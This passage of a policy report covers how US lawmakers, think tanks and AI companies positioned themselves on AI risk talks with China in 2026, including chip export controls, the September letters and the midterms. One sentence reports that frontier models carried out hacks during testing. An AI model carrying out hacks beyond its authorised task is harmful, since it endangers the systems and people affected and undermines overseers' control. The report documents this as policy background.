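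When Trump met Xi in Busan on October 30, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were sponsoring a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced AI chips, according to the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar later warned businesses that the Busan truce was "only a temporary one-year commitment" and that China often broke its promises, the research company Kharon reported.

He also objected when Trump approved the H200 sales. In a letter to the Commerce Department, he argued that the decision could undercut the advantage over China that Trump had won in his first term. The House Select Committee on China requested a briefing on the analysis behind the decision. On chips, this senior Republican was therefore closer to most Democrats than to Trump.

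### The talks become a political question

In April 2026, hardly anyone in Congress was asking for AI cooperation with China. Responsible Statecraft called Bernie Sanders the only prominent politician who wanted serious international cooperation on AI risk. According to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he was breaking with the dominant view in both parties that AI is a race. Critics quoted by Fox News attacked him for hosting experts with links to China's science ministry.

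Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who spoke at Sanders's event, saw a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" forming. Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and some Republican senators share Sanders's alarm about AI, but that does not mean they support talks with Beijing. Hawley, who has proposed restrictions on AI in medicine and banking, also wrote the bill to separate American AI from China.

After Trump and Bessent adopted the idea of talks in May, Semafor found that lawmakers' reactions did not divide neatly by party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the administration and wanted "some kind of international agreement" on the parameters. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner.

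Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argued for limited talks. In a May 13 letter to Bessent and other officials (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026), he called it "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the summit's agenda. He rejected a "grand bargain" or anything like arms control because he expected China to cheat and thought AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. He also wanted the United States to be the first to build AI that improves itself.

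Banks suggested a test for choosing topics. If the United States would want to adopt a policy for its own security even knowing that China might cheat, it should ask China to do the same. Screening models for help with biological weapons passes easily, because Americans are safer if American models refuse to help, whatever Chinese models do. A cap on computing power fails, because a country that kept to it alone would lose its lead. The incident channel is a closer case, because Washington would only sometimes gain from reporting an American accident if Beijing never reported its own.

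Banks's test leads to nearly the same agenda as Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", so Banks, a conservative senator, and Sheehan, a specialist who favours cooperation, could support the same first meetings. Banks also asked which incidents AI companies should have to report to the US government. Triolo wants domestic reporting rules of this kind in place before the two governments alert each other.

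Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, hardly discussed the talks. When asked in May how Washington should approach them, he said it should not sell China chips. He called each chip "a little Chinese hacker" that could distil American models or work against the Pentagon, according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026).

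Some Democrats were just as preoccupied with chips. Ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed the planned discussion of non-state actors but warned that "AI safety talks cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender." They objected to the sale of advanced chips to Alibaba and Tencent. *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) gives the priorities of seven Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Krishnamoorthi did not want Trump to trade away export controls, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii did not want him to "give away our chips". None of the seven requested talks on AI risk, not even Khanna, who had called for better communication while in Beijing eight months earlier.

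### The September letters

By September many more Democrats wanted talks. Twenty-nine House Democrats, led by Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 18. They asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and a dialogue between researchers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). The governments agreed on an incident channel a week later, but the administration had already been working on its own proposal, so the letter probably had little influence on the agreement.

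Seventeen Democratic senators went further on September 23. In a letter led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, they urged Trump to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, with technical ways to check compliance. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* reports that the senators compared the task with US-Soviet nuclear negotiations, in which two hostile powers had agreed on verification. But Banks had cited the same history to argue that adversaries often broke their nuclear agreements.

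The 17 senators who signed were a little more than a third of the 47-member Democratic caucus, and the House signatories were a much smaller share of the House Democratic caucus. No Republican signed either letter, which suggests that support for a binding agreement comes almost entirely from Democrats. It does not show that Republicans opposed talks, since a Republican president was about to hold some.

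Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, wanted more than the Van Hollen group did. Before the Beijing summit, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders had asked Trump and Xi to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence, by which he meant AI smarter than any human and able to act beyond human control. In early September he and Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the United States, pause advanced AI until a regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

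Supporting an agreement did not make Democrats more willing to sell chips. Elizabeth Warren signed the Van Hollen letter and appeared the same day at a news conference with Kim and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described the news conference as part of a Democratic effort to press Trump on China. Schumer wanted tighter limits on China's access to chips and chip-making tools.

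Reactions to the summit mostly followed party lines. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised it for bringing stability and mentioned the discussions on AI, though he added that the United States must continue to lead. The Democrat Ron Wyden accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Some of this support and criticism would probably have been reversed under a Democratic president, but nobody knows how many Republicans would still defend the same dialogue.

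### Think tanks and companies

Conservative policy advice in 2026 left some room for talks. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief published two weeks before the September summit, Harding (2026) accepted that the presidents might discuss safety guardrails, but told US officials to remain sceptical that guardrails they could not enforce or verify would restrain China. He was much firmer on hardware and wanted Trump to reject any agreement that would send more of the most advanced chips to China or weaken existing controls. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the L.A. Times that the administration seemed "ready to engage, but rightfully cautious".

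Few people defended loosening chip export controls in return for a safety pact. One who did was Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the controls "an act of aggression" and thought Washington should consider such a trade, according to Domino Theory. He reasoned that the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI, so they were not worth protecting at all costs. McGuire, who also writes for the Council, wants tighter controls for nearly the opposite reason.

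The AI industry was also divided. The employees who signed July's open letter wanted Washington to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. When asked in September about regulation under a Democratic Congress, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, stressed the American lead, saying, "You cannot do safety from second place." A person can hold both positions, but they lead to different advice if China asks for something that would narrow the gap.

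### What the midterms may change

Democrats won the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, and will take control of Congress in January 2027. Two days after the vote, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology, called for a "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He said China's leaders did not want rogue AI agents breaking into their computers and water utilities any more than Americans did (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

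The change will probably matter most in the committees. Meeks, who led the House letter, is in line to replace Mast as chairman of Foreign Affairs, and Khanna could lead the select committee on China if the new House renews it. On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the select committee under Moolenaar published a joint investigation of how American companies come to depend on Chinese models, which it announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). New chairmen could call Bessent to explain what the dialogue has done and who staffs the incident channel, which neither government has said publicly.

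House Democrats may spend more of their time on American companies. In early December they signalled that they would investigate AI firms and seek new regulations after frontier models carried out hacks during testing, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). This could help the talks indirectly, because a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government would give American officials information to send through the channel.

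Congress cannot make a president negotiate, and its Democratic majority will have limited power over any deal. The kind of treaty Sanders wants needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so many Republicans would have to support it. Trump can also veto a bill that orders him to seek an agreement. Democrats also disagree on how far to go. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, who signed the House letter, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Blumenthal had doubts about talking to China at all.

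The new majority is likely to be tougher on chips than Trump. At least 19 Democratic senators criticised his looser chip policy in a statement on the September summit. Reuters interpreted the statement as a sign of how the party might treat Beijing if it won Congress, in a report carried by The Straits Times, *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*. Some Republicans would join the Democrats. New chip limits might then anger Beijing just as the new chairmen were asking for more dialogue.

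### Whether Beijing has been steadier

Beijing's public language has changed less than Washington's, because Xi has been in power the whole time and Chinese officials have said throughout that they are open to dialogue on AI. This comparison makes China look slightly better than it should, since China did not have to maintain a policy through a change of leader. China also did little to revive the talks in 2025.

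Beijing did change what it wanted from the talks. In Geneva its delegation pressed for relief from export controls, but in 2026 Beijing accepted an AI dialogue that left them out. Kyle Chan told the L.A. Times that China had become more worried about losing control of AI, and that Xi had named this risk in a major speech in July. In September China's spy chief warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. A US official said the article reflected what people in Xi's government were saying privately. Remler thought it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, especially while it believed it was behind.

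### How far the claim holds

Edelman is right that a Democratic and a Republican administration both decided to discuss AI risks with China, although neither trusted it. Sun's claim that Washington recognises a need to "maintain" engagement is too strong, because there was no official engagement for more than two years. In Congress, support for talks grew quickly in 2026 but is too recent to show continuity. Opposition to selling China advanced chips is older and has firmer support in both parties.

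Officials can say talks are necessary without holding any, so their conduct is better evidence of support than their statements. The claim that support has continued would fail if Washington let the new dialogue lapse while Beijing was still willing to meet, if the next president abandoned it without a Chinese provocation, or if Congress cut off its funding. Congress did something similar in 2011, when it barred NASA from using its funds to work directly with China without special approval. If the dialogue survived the change of president in January 2029, particularly a change of party, that would be much better evidence of continuity than anything available now.
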